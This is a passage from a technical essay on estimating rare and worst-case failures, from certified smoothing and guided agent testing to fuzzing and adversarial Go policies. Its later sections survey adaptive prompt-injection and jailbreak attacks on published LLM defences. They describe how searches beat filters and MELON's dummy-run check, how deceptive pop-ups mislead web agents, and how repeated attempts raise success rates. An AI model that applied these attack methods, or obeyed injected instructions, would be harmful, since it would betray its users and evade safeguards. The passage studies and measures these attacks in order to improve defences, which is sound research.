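The same geometry can also protect a classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a new one, g. Given an input, g adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs f on each, and returns the most common answer. If f gives that answer with probability p_A > 1/2, then g gives the same answer for every input within the radius

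R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.1 and p_A = 99%, the radius is again 0.23. A 1% error rate in noise implies that a linear classifier has an error 0.23 away, and it also guarantees that g's answer stays the same up to that distance.

Suppose an attacker shifts the image by δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. On the old cloud, f gives the original answer 99% of the time. The wrong answers on the other 1% take up the largest share of the new cloud when they lie where the new cloud's density is highest relative to the old cloud's, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains for smoothing in general. For Gaussian noise, these are the points beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. In this worst case, f gives the original answer on the new cloud with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. That probability stays above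 one half as long as |δ| is less than R.

An average under noise can support a worst-case guarantee here because the defender adds the noise after the attacker has fixed the input. The attacker can move the centre of the cloud of noisy copies but can't choose where in the cloud each copy falls. In the previous section's terms, a shift of 0.23 is a departure of 2.7 nats from the old cloud. If we knew only that the departure was at most 2.7 nats, the probability of a wrong answer could rise from 1% to about 72%. Because we also know the shape of the noise, we can bound that probability at 50%.

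The guarantee covers only a small ball. It can't be made larger without more information about f, because Cohen and colleagues prove that for any larger shift some classifier with the same p_A would change g's answer. They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified at that radius | Noise σ |
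|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change a thousand pixels by 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale, or one pixel by the full 255. A sticker on a road sign could easily exceed that. The percentages are also averages over test photographs, so an attacker who can choose the starting photograph can pick one without a certificate.

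Certification is also slow, because the defender has to estimate p_A by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet and left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius wrongly. Everyday predictions need far fewer copies, but g abstains when the vote is too close. An attacker can make g abstain often, even inside the certified ball, by shifting an image until the vote is nearly tied.

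### Tolerating a small failing fraction

Robey and colleagues propose a standard called *probabilistic robustness*, which also measures how often a classifier fails near an input. An input passes if the classifier is right on all but a fraction ρ of the points around it. But the classifier still answers each input directly, without taking a vote over noisy copies, so an attacker can submit a point from the failing fraction.

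Robey and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. With ρ = 1%, their method passed on 88.55% of the test images, compared with 79.17% for ordinary training and 82.90% for the best method that trains against attacks. When a gradient search chose the changes, their classifier was right on 0.71% of the images, compared with 1.25% for ordinary training and 50.02% for the method that trains against attacks.

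"Probabilistically Robust Learning" also proves, for a simple model with two Gaussian classes, that the accuracy lost by requiring probabilistic robustness shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, for any fixed ρ above zero, where ρ is the fraction of changes on which the model may fail. The accuracy lost by requiring robustness to every change does not shrink. The difference arises because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to any flat plane through its centre. If the neighbourhood is a ball in 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary that cuts off 1% of it passes about 4% of the radius from the centre. A model allowed to fail on that 1% loses little accuracy because it has to do little more than classify the centre correctly.

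Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* that the size of the failing fraction is still worth measuring, because errors are harder to find when they fill less of the neighbourhood. That is true of random search, but the gradient search fooled Robey and colleagues' classifier slightly more often than the ordinarily trained one, even though Robey and colleagues' classifier had fewer errors around its test images. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty also depends on the search method, and they recommend their measure more for understanding and debugging models than for security.

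## Programs that search for failures

If the average failure rate is p, a tester who draws inputs at random needs about 1/p tests on average to see a failure. A tester who knew f(x), the chance that the system fails on input x, would find a failure fastest by repeatedly running the input with the highest f(x). Search can therefore speed up testing by a factor of at most max f divided by p. That factor is a million for System A, which always fails on its one bad input, and 1 for System B, which is equally likely to fail on every input. Nobody knows f in advance for a real system, so a search has to rely on clues about which inputs are likely to fail.

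### Learning where to look

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, learned such clues from weaker versions of the system under test. They trained programs, or agents, for two simulated tasks. One agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose and failed if the body fell. Testers could choose the track or the pose but could not control the other random events in the simulation.

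A neural network can learn to predict which starting poses lead to failure, but it needs recorded failures to learn from. The finished humanoid agent fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, so even 300,000 episodes, the length of its training, would yield only about three falls. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in training, when the agent fell far more often. Their network took a starting pose and the stage of training, and predicted the chance of a fall.

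This can work if, for example, the chance of a fall is g(x)·h(θ), where g(x) measures how awkward pose x is and h(θ) measures how weak the agent is at training stage θ. Weak agents fall often enough to provide the data for learning g. An error in h for the finished agent multiplies every pose's score by the same number, so the search still ranks the poses in the same order.

To find a failure, the researchers drew a batch of starts from the ordinary distribution, simulated only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new batches until the agent failed. The average number of episodes needed, as a median over five agents with the range in brackets, was:

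| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) | 3,100 |
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) | 198 |

Picking the best of n random poses makes any given pose at most n times more likely to be simulated, so a 3,100-fold gain requires screening at least 3,100 poses per simulated episode. This was worthwhile because a prediction takes far less compute than a simulation. For the median humanoid, the expected time to find a fall dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

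A random test of the humanoid over 10,000 episodes would have had about a 91% chance of finding no falls. Even a random test that ran as long as the training did would have had about a 7% chance of finding none.

Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starts that had caused failures during training. This took a median of 10,000 episodes for the humanoid, but one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those starts while still failing on others. The predictor has a related weakness, since it relies on the finished agent failing in roughly the same ways as the weaker ones. If a new kind of failure appears late in training, the predictor may direct the search away from it.

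### Estimating the ordinary failure rate from a search

The guided search made the humanoid fall about once in 33 episodes, far more often than in ordinary use. *Importance sampling* recovers the ordinary failure rate by weighting the test results. Suppose a tester draws n inputs from Q instead of P, and let Cᵢ be 1 if test i fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ Cᵢ · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

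The weight P(x)/Q(x) is the inverse of the density ratio, so a failure on an input that is a thousand times as likely under Q as under P counts as a thousandth of a failure. On average, input x contributes Q(x)·f(x)·P(x)/Q(x) = P(x)·f(x), and these contributions add up to p. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning correct on average, as long as every input that contributes to p has some probability under Q.

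For example, suppose a tester correctly suspects that one of System A's inputs causes failures and sends it half the time. Each failure then has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or two in a million. About half of 100 tests fail, so the estimated failure rate is about one in a million, with a typical error of 10%. Random testing would need about 100 million tests to be as accurate.

The unweighted results thus show how often the system fails when someone selects inputs this way, and the weighted results from the same tests estimate how often it fails in ordinary use. The best Q is different for each purpose. The quickest way to find a failure is to test only the input with the highest f(x), but an estimate must account for every input that can fail. Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate is most precise when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)·√f(x).

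They used their predictor in place of f and counted the episodes needed to estimate the true failure rate within a factor of three 95% of the time. The humanoid needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000, and driving needed 750 instead of 11,000. These 34-fold and 14-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure.

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong almost every time. Suppose System A has a second bad input, and the tester's Q gives it a probability of only one in a billion. The true failure rate is then two in a million, but 100 tests will almost always give an estimate of about one in a million. About one in ten million such batches will include the second input, with a weight of 1,000, and give an estimate of 10, even though a probability can't exceed 1. The average over all batches is correct, but no tester will run enough of them for the errors to average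 out.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator will often underestimate the failure rate if the predictor underrates some failures. They suggest also running ordinary random tests and using those results if they turn up several failures. Running both takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024) later applied importance sampling to language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They studied three small models with one, two and four layers. Each model always produced the token (a word or part of a word) that it scored highest. The inputs were random sequences of tokens from eight simple distributions, such as fragments of Spanish text or Python code.

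For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through the model to measure how often it produced each token. They picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, then tested how well different methods could estimate those probabilities using only 65,536 runs. With that many runs, random sampling would usually find no examples of a given token and estimate its probability as zero.

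Two of the methods used importance sampling. They calculated which changes to the input would raise the target token's score, then sampled inputs containing those changes more often. One method chose each input token independently, while the other moved through whole sequences step by step, using a technique adapted from a program that searches for prompts to defeat a language model's safeguards. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

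These estimators work only if the search succeeds. If it finds no input that produces the target token, every Cᵢ in the formula is zero, and so is the estimate. The tester can't tell whether the true probability is one in a million, one in a trillion or zero. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a random-looking 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a particular number, so importance sampling would fail. But the probability of getting that number is easy to estimate by treating the output as random, which gives 2⁻²⁵⁶.

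Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a method that does not need to find an input that produces the target token. For each run, it records the activations, the numbers the model computes just before scoring the possible outputs, and splits them into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, so that 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and counts how many would produce the target token. This method was better than random sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. It assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

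*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and distributions and found that the importance-sampling estimates were often exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, because their score could not handle zeros. The adjustment used a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which someone estimating an unknown failure rate would not have. Parulekar and Liu introduced a score that can handle zeros without adjustment.

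They also proposed an estimator based on *splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a sample has a one-in-ten chance of clearing each of six hurdles after clearing the ones before it, it has a one-in-a-million chance of clearing all six. We can estimate the probability of clearing each hurdle from a modest number of samples. After each hurdle, we discard the samples that failed, copy those that passed, and randomly alter the copies. Parulekar and Liu applied this to a model's internal activations, with each hurdle requiring the target token's score to be closer to the highest score.

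When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did better than the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the pairing method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the pairing method did best because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu stress that neither kind of estimate is a certified bound. The sampler can produce activations that no real text would cause, and its model of ordinary activations is only approximate. Even the reference values are uncertain, since a one-in-a-billion token turns up about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

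### Fuzzers and residual risk

A *fuzzer* is a program that generates many inputs to make other software fail. Many fuzzers use coverage feedback. They record which parts of the code each input runs, keep the inputs that reach new parts, and modify those to make more inputs.

Suppose a program crashes only if its input begins with the four letters FUZZ, which it checks one at a time. Random four-byte inputs would take about 4.3 billion tries on average to crash it. A fuzzer with coverage feedback keeps each input that gets another letter right, because that input reaches new code. If the fuzzer changes one of the four bytes at random on each try, it needs about 1,024 tries per letter, or about 4,100 in total. The advantage disappears if the program compares all four letters in a single step, because a partly correct input then reaches no new code.

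When a fuzzer finds no crashes, engineers want to know the *residual risk*, the chance that the next input would cause one. Marcel Böhme adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how many animals belong to species they haven't yet seen, treating each path through the code as a species. If the fuzzer has run n inputs and u paths have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about u/n. This is because any of the n inputs could have come last, and it would have been new only if no other input took its path. If we count a crash as a new path, the chance of a first crash can't exceed the chance of a new path. With ten million inputs and 50 paths seen once, the chance of a new path is about five in a million.

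This estimate assumes that the fuzzer draws every input from the same distribution, but coverage feedback changes the distribution during the run. In the FUZZ example, no single change to a starting input with no correct letters can cause a crash. Once the fuzzer has found the first three letters, one change in 1,024 causes a crash. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the standard estimators can substantially understate the risk for this reason, and they proposed corrections.

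Even a corrected figure applies only to the fuzzer that produced it. Suppose a program rejects any file whose checksum, a number computed from the rest of the file, is wrong. A fuzzer that changes files without updating the checksum might run for months with almost no residual risk, because its inputs rarely get past the first check. Another fuzzer that recalculates the checksum could find a crash within minutes. To apply the first fuzzer's figure to the second, engineers would need to know the most by which the second could be likelier to produce any given input. They rarely know this for another fuzzer or a human attacker. The figure is more useful for deciding when to stop a fuzzer or try a different one.

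In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied almost 300 open-source programs. They found that twice as many machines could find the same bugs in half the time, but that finding linearly more new bugs in a fixed time took exponentially more machines.

Suppose a tenth of a fuzzer's inputs trigger one bug in a program, a hundredth trigger another, a thousandth trigger a third, and so on. The fuzzer then needs about ten times as many inputs to find each further bug. In Anderson's example of a million bugs, by contrast, every bug is equally hard to find, so twice as much testing finds about twice as many until few remain. If some bugs are much harder to find than others, an attacker with the same fuzzer and fewer machines will mostly find bugs the defender already knows about. A different fuzzer may find the bugs in a different order.

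### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

In a board game, an attacker must use legal moves to reach a position that the program handles badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to do this against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Each attacking program learned by playing against an unchanging copy of KataGo. It could predict KataGo's moves by running KataGo's neural network on any position, but the researchers did not use the network's weights.

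The first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. This opponent won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule against passing too early, the same opponent lost all 1,000 games.

Researchers trained a second opponent against a repaired version of KataGo. The opponent lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on high-end home hardware. Training the opponent took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

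The opponent was weak enough at Go to lose to amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often fell only one move before it lost the ring. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the game records. He used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, and also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Amateurs and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

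KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a repaired version that examined 32 positions per move. But after further training against repaired versions, the opponent won 47% of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. One alternated nine times between training a new opponent and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design, in case the original design had caused the weakness. New ring attacks beat all of them:

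| Program attacked | Attacker's win rate | Positions examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 97% | 4,096 |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the attackers received different amounts of training and the programs looked ahead by different amounts. Looking further ahead usually helped the defender. The attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when the defender searched 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research organization behind the work. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the compute used for the nine-round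 defence, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions and 4% when it searched 4,096.

Defending against a known attack took relatively little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training KataGo to beat them. But KataGo's training did not carry over well to new attacks. It could learn to beat one version of the ring and still lose to the next, although people could easily handle the different versions. The December 2023 network, searching 512 positions per move, also lost 91% of games to an unrelated attack in which it needlessly gave away two stones. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work, if researchers can find ways to produce them with less computing power.

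The KataGo project has since released stronger networks, including some in March and April 2026. Wang, Tseng and their colleagues attacked networks from May 2024 or earlier, so their results don't show whether the newer ones have the same weakness.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a program that searches directly for situations in which game-playing agents do badly, without training an opponent. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents wrote attacks on driving software in a simulator while another agent wrote defences, over eight rounds. Partway through, the attackers began to target the new defences themselves. In 40 matches on a road with no other traffic, the car reached its goal 18 times, ran out of time 16 times and crashed 6 times. The driving experiment was run only once, which is too little to show whether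 attack or defence was gaining.

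## Attackers who adapt to language models

A language model accepts almost any text, so an attacker has far more freedom than KataGo's opponents, who had to play legal moves. In a *jailbreak*, a user words a request so that the model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes. Researchers have published many defences against both. They usually report an *attack success rate*, which is the share of attempts that succeed or of attack goals that are achieved.

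### Twelve defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They used four kinds of search. One followed the model's gradients to choose replacement words, and another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks. A third kept a pool of promising attacks and had a language model modify them. The fourth was an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 human participants. All four repeat the same cycle of proposing attacks, scoring them and using the best to write the next ones.

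For each defence, the researchers picked the searches they thought most likely to work. The automated ones reached these success rates:

| How the defence works | Defences | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95%, over 95%, 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
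| Screens text with a separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Uses a hidden test to detect injections | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80%, 95% |

The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers followed each defence's original test procedure where they could. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on a task the attacker substituted for the user's. That accuracy was about as high as with no defence.

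Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking, had a success rate as low as 1% against these defenses. The search raised the success rate to over 95% against both. One successful attack presented the malicious action as a step the user's task required, so repeating the user's request did not help.

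MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same actions again, MELON attributes them to hidden instructions. A search that used no information about this check succeeded 76% of the time. When the search used full information about MELON, it produced instructions that applied only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%. MELON's secret is part of its design and stays the same between uses, unlike System B's random numbers, so an attacker who learns it once can keep using it.

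On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

### Why a fixed attack set is an average-case test

A fixed list of attacks is a reference distribution that gives each attack equal weight. The success rate on the list is the average of f(x), the chance that the model fails on attack x. The attacks predate a new defence, so they can't target its weaknesses, but the defence's designers can study the list and adjust the defence until the success rate falls. Nasr and colleagues argue that defences built from known attacks often overfit to them, and that new attacks will inevitably differ from those on the list.

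A longer list of attacks does not solve this if the attacks are alike. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a simple filter, a language model that deletes suspicious instructions from whatever an agent's tools return. On AgentDojo's 949 security tests, the filter cut the attack success rate from 58% to zero. If the tests were independent draws, zero successes in 949 would put the true rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But all 949 used the same attack template, so the bound would apply only to more attacks built from that template, not to newly worded ones. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak and propose adding adaptive ones.

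A low attack success rate may also reflect the model more than the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would appear to work. Spotlighting held fixed attacks to a success rate of about 1% in Nasr and colleagues' test, but let 42% through when Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o.

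Adaptive tests can also understate the danger, because their search can miss attacks that would work. *MetaPI* (2026) reports that a GPT model used as the attacker succeeded only 29% of the time because its safety training made it refuse to write the attacks. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes another defence, tested it with an optimizer that never received a useful signal about which attacks were better. The paper does not count the optimizer's failure as evidence of robustness, and it claims protection only against attacks chosen independently of the defended model.

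### Adaptive tests in 2026

Later studies have mostly confirmed the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, though its size varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed and adaptive attacks on each of several defences. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These averages include defences that were already weak against fixed attacks. Some of the defences that had looked strongest let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks.

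In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activations. They gave the attacker full access to the model and the detector, and optimized each attack both to get a harmful answer and to look harmless to the detector. One existing detector caught almost none of these attacks. Their own detector, which tracks how the activations change from layer to layer, still caught 85% of attacks on one model. They also designed the adaptive attack on their own detector, so an independent attacker might do better.

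Other defences use ordinary code outside the model to restrict what it can do, for example by controlling which data can reach which tool. If such a rule has no loopholes, no text can make the model break it, so the failures it covers are removed from the failure set and the first premise no longer holds for them. The restriction can make the model less useful. In figures collected by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, one such defence, CaMeL, stopped every fixed attack, but the agent completed only 54% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 83% without a defence.

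Loopholes are also possible, and CaMeL's designers demonstrated some ways information can leak. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most of the evidence for these defences comes from fixed attacks, as it did for the earlier defences before adaptive attackers broke them. *MetaPI* later tested a range of defences on one model with adaptive attacks and found none that kept the agent both secure and useful.

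### Whether the attackers are realistic

One objection to these tests is that they give the attacker advantages a real attacker wouldn't have. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls the assumptions in its adaptive tests "deliberately permissive". The attacker optimizes directly against the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers typically don't know the exact system they will face, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

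Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as in cryptography. But they don't count a defence as secure for this reason if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. The reply justifies calling the defences broken, but it leaves open how many real attackers would carry out such attacks, which depends on factors such as the hours of expert effort required.

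Some successful attacks need few attempts. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, placed deceptive pop-ups on copies of real websites and let the attacker revise each one for at most ten rounds. The attacker knew how the defence worked but had no access to its weights. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both across 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and across 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. Attacks that worked on one agent also worked on others without changes. An attacker could therefore refine an attack on their own agent, where the victim can't detect the failed attempts.

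### Success after repeated attempts

An attacker who does not adapt may still succeed by repeating a request, because a language model's output is usually partly random and the model may grant a request it refused before. If attempts at a goal succeed independently with probability θ, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is again 1 − (1 − θ)^N. The overall success rate after N attempts at each goal is the average of this probability over all the attacker's goals, some of which are much harder than others.

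Hughes and colleagues showed in 2024 that the share of goals reached grows predictably with the number of attempts. They found that the negative logarithm of the success rate follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by about the same factor. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) offers a model that can produce such a curve. It assumes that θ varies between goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The success rate after N attempts is then

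ASR(N) = 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. For large N, the share of goals the attacker has not reached shrinks in proportion to N^−α. When that share is small, it nearly equals the negative logarithm of the success rate, so the model gives a power law too. For α = 1, the formula simplifies to N/(β + N).

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a test by Gray Swan, a security firm, that we can compare with the formula:

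| Attempts | Reported success rate | If every goal were equally hard | Beta model with α = 1, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 33% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 83% |

The Beta model matches the first two figures closely but overestimates the third by 20 points, because more goals resist repeated attempts than the model predicts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports the same problem with jailbreaks. Some goals succeeded on nearly every attempt, and many failed on all 100. Adding a group of goals with zero chance of success did not fix the model, so the paper draws no conclusions beyond 100 attempts.

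Some developers now report attack success rates by number of attempts in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. According to a mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat, a technology news site, Anthropic did so, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no prompt-injection test for its Gemini models. The results depend heavily on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With extra safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

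Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 shows how much the unit of counting matters. In a coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each, these shares succeeded when the models reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |

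Successful attempts became about 13 times rarer, but the number of scenarios the attacker could break fell by less than half. The number of scenarios is the more relevant measure for an attacker who needs one success and can make 200 attempts. Adding a program that inspects incoming text for injected instructions reduced Opus 5's figures to 0.18% of attempts and 4 scenarios.

The attacker in this test had trained on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models, so an attacker trained on Opus 5 might do better. The same caution applies to a newer Gray Swan benchmark, which consists of 1,130 attacks that people wrote for a competition and that worked on several models. Attacks against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time after one attempt and 2.0% after 15, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The benchmark replaced an older one that Claude models had nearly mastered,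 so these figures aren't comparable with those for Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it includes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that in October the smaller Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than the larger 5.5 models on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating graphical interfaces.

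Schneier (2026) concludes in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) also sees progress but still advises against using these models where an injection could do irreversible damage. He notes that 6,000 failed attempts can't rule out that a more sophisticated attacker would succeed. If those attempts were independent draws, they would show that fewer than about one in 2,000 attempts of the same kind succeed.

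Counting successes over many attempts also magnifies the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless answer in a hundred as harmful, a model that never fails will appear to fail on 87% of goals after 200 attempts at each. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed on 100% of goals when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The figure was 50% when a language model judged the answers and 42% in an informal manual review.

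What counts as success also depends on the attacker's needs. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes between succeeding at least once in N attempts and succeeding in all N. A prompt that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten attempts, but only a 0.1% chance of working in all ten.

### Forecasting the worst query

A developer might test a model on a thousand queries before releasing it to users who will send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from the small test how dangerous the worst query in a much larger sample will be. They use each query's *elicitation probability*, which is f(x), the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. If the model refuses all thousand queries, a pass-or-fail test can't distinguish a query that would succeed once in a thousand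 attempts from one that would succeed once in a billion, but their elicitation probabilities differ a millionfold.

Estimating such small probabilities by sampling answers would take far too long. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead used the model's next-word probabilities to calculate how likely it was to produce a specific harmful answer, or a key word in it. This is much faster, but it can miss harmful answers worded differently.

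The forecast concerns the threshold Q(n) that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest elicitation probability to expect among n queries. The method has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
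3. Extend the line to the much smaller share, 1/n, that matters in the larger sample, and convert the score there back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel shape, which makes the line approximately straight and −ln Q(n) a power law in n. Suppose the threshold is 0.01% for one query in 100 and 0.1% for one in 1,000. Then −ln Q(n) falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Each further tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 0.75 again, so the threshold is about 0.56% for one query in 10,000 and 2.1% for one in 100,000.

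Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small subsets, and checked them against larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In their tests of the single worst query, 72% of forecasts across all sample sizes were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Because the forecast relies on only ten scores, it can vary considerably between test samples. It can also miss a highly effective kind of query that is too rare to appear in the test.

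The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and the misuse experiments cover only attackers who do not adapt. The forecast still allows for some selection, since it estimates how well an attacker who draws 90,000 queries from that distribution and keeps the best one will do.

An attacker who revises each query after seeing the model's last answer no longer draws from that distribution. Setting n to his number of queries would not correct the forecast, because a few informative answers can help him far more than the same number of random draws, as they did against System A.

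## Optimizers that find failures without meaning to

The fuzzers, Go opponents and jailbreak searches described so far were designed to find failures. An optimizer can also find failures that nobody wants, as in the earlier example of the design checker that gave full marks to one worthless design. The argument's fourth premise, that the chooser's goal leads to a failing input, therefore doesn't require malice.

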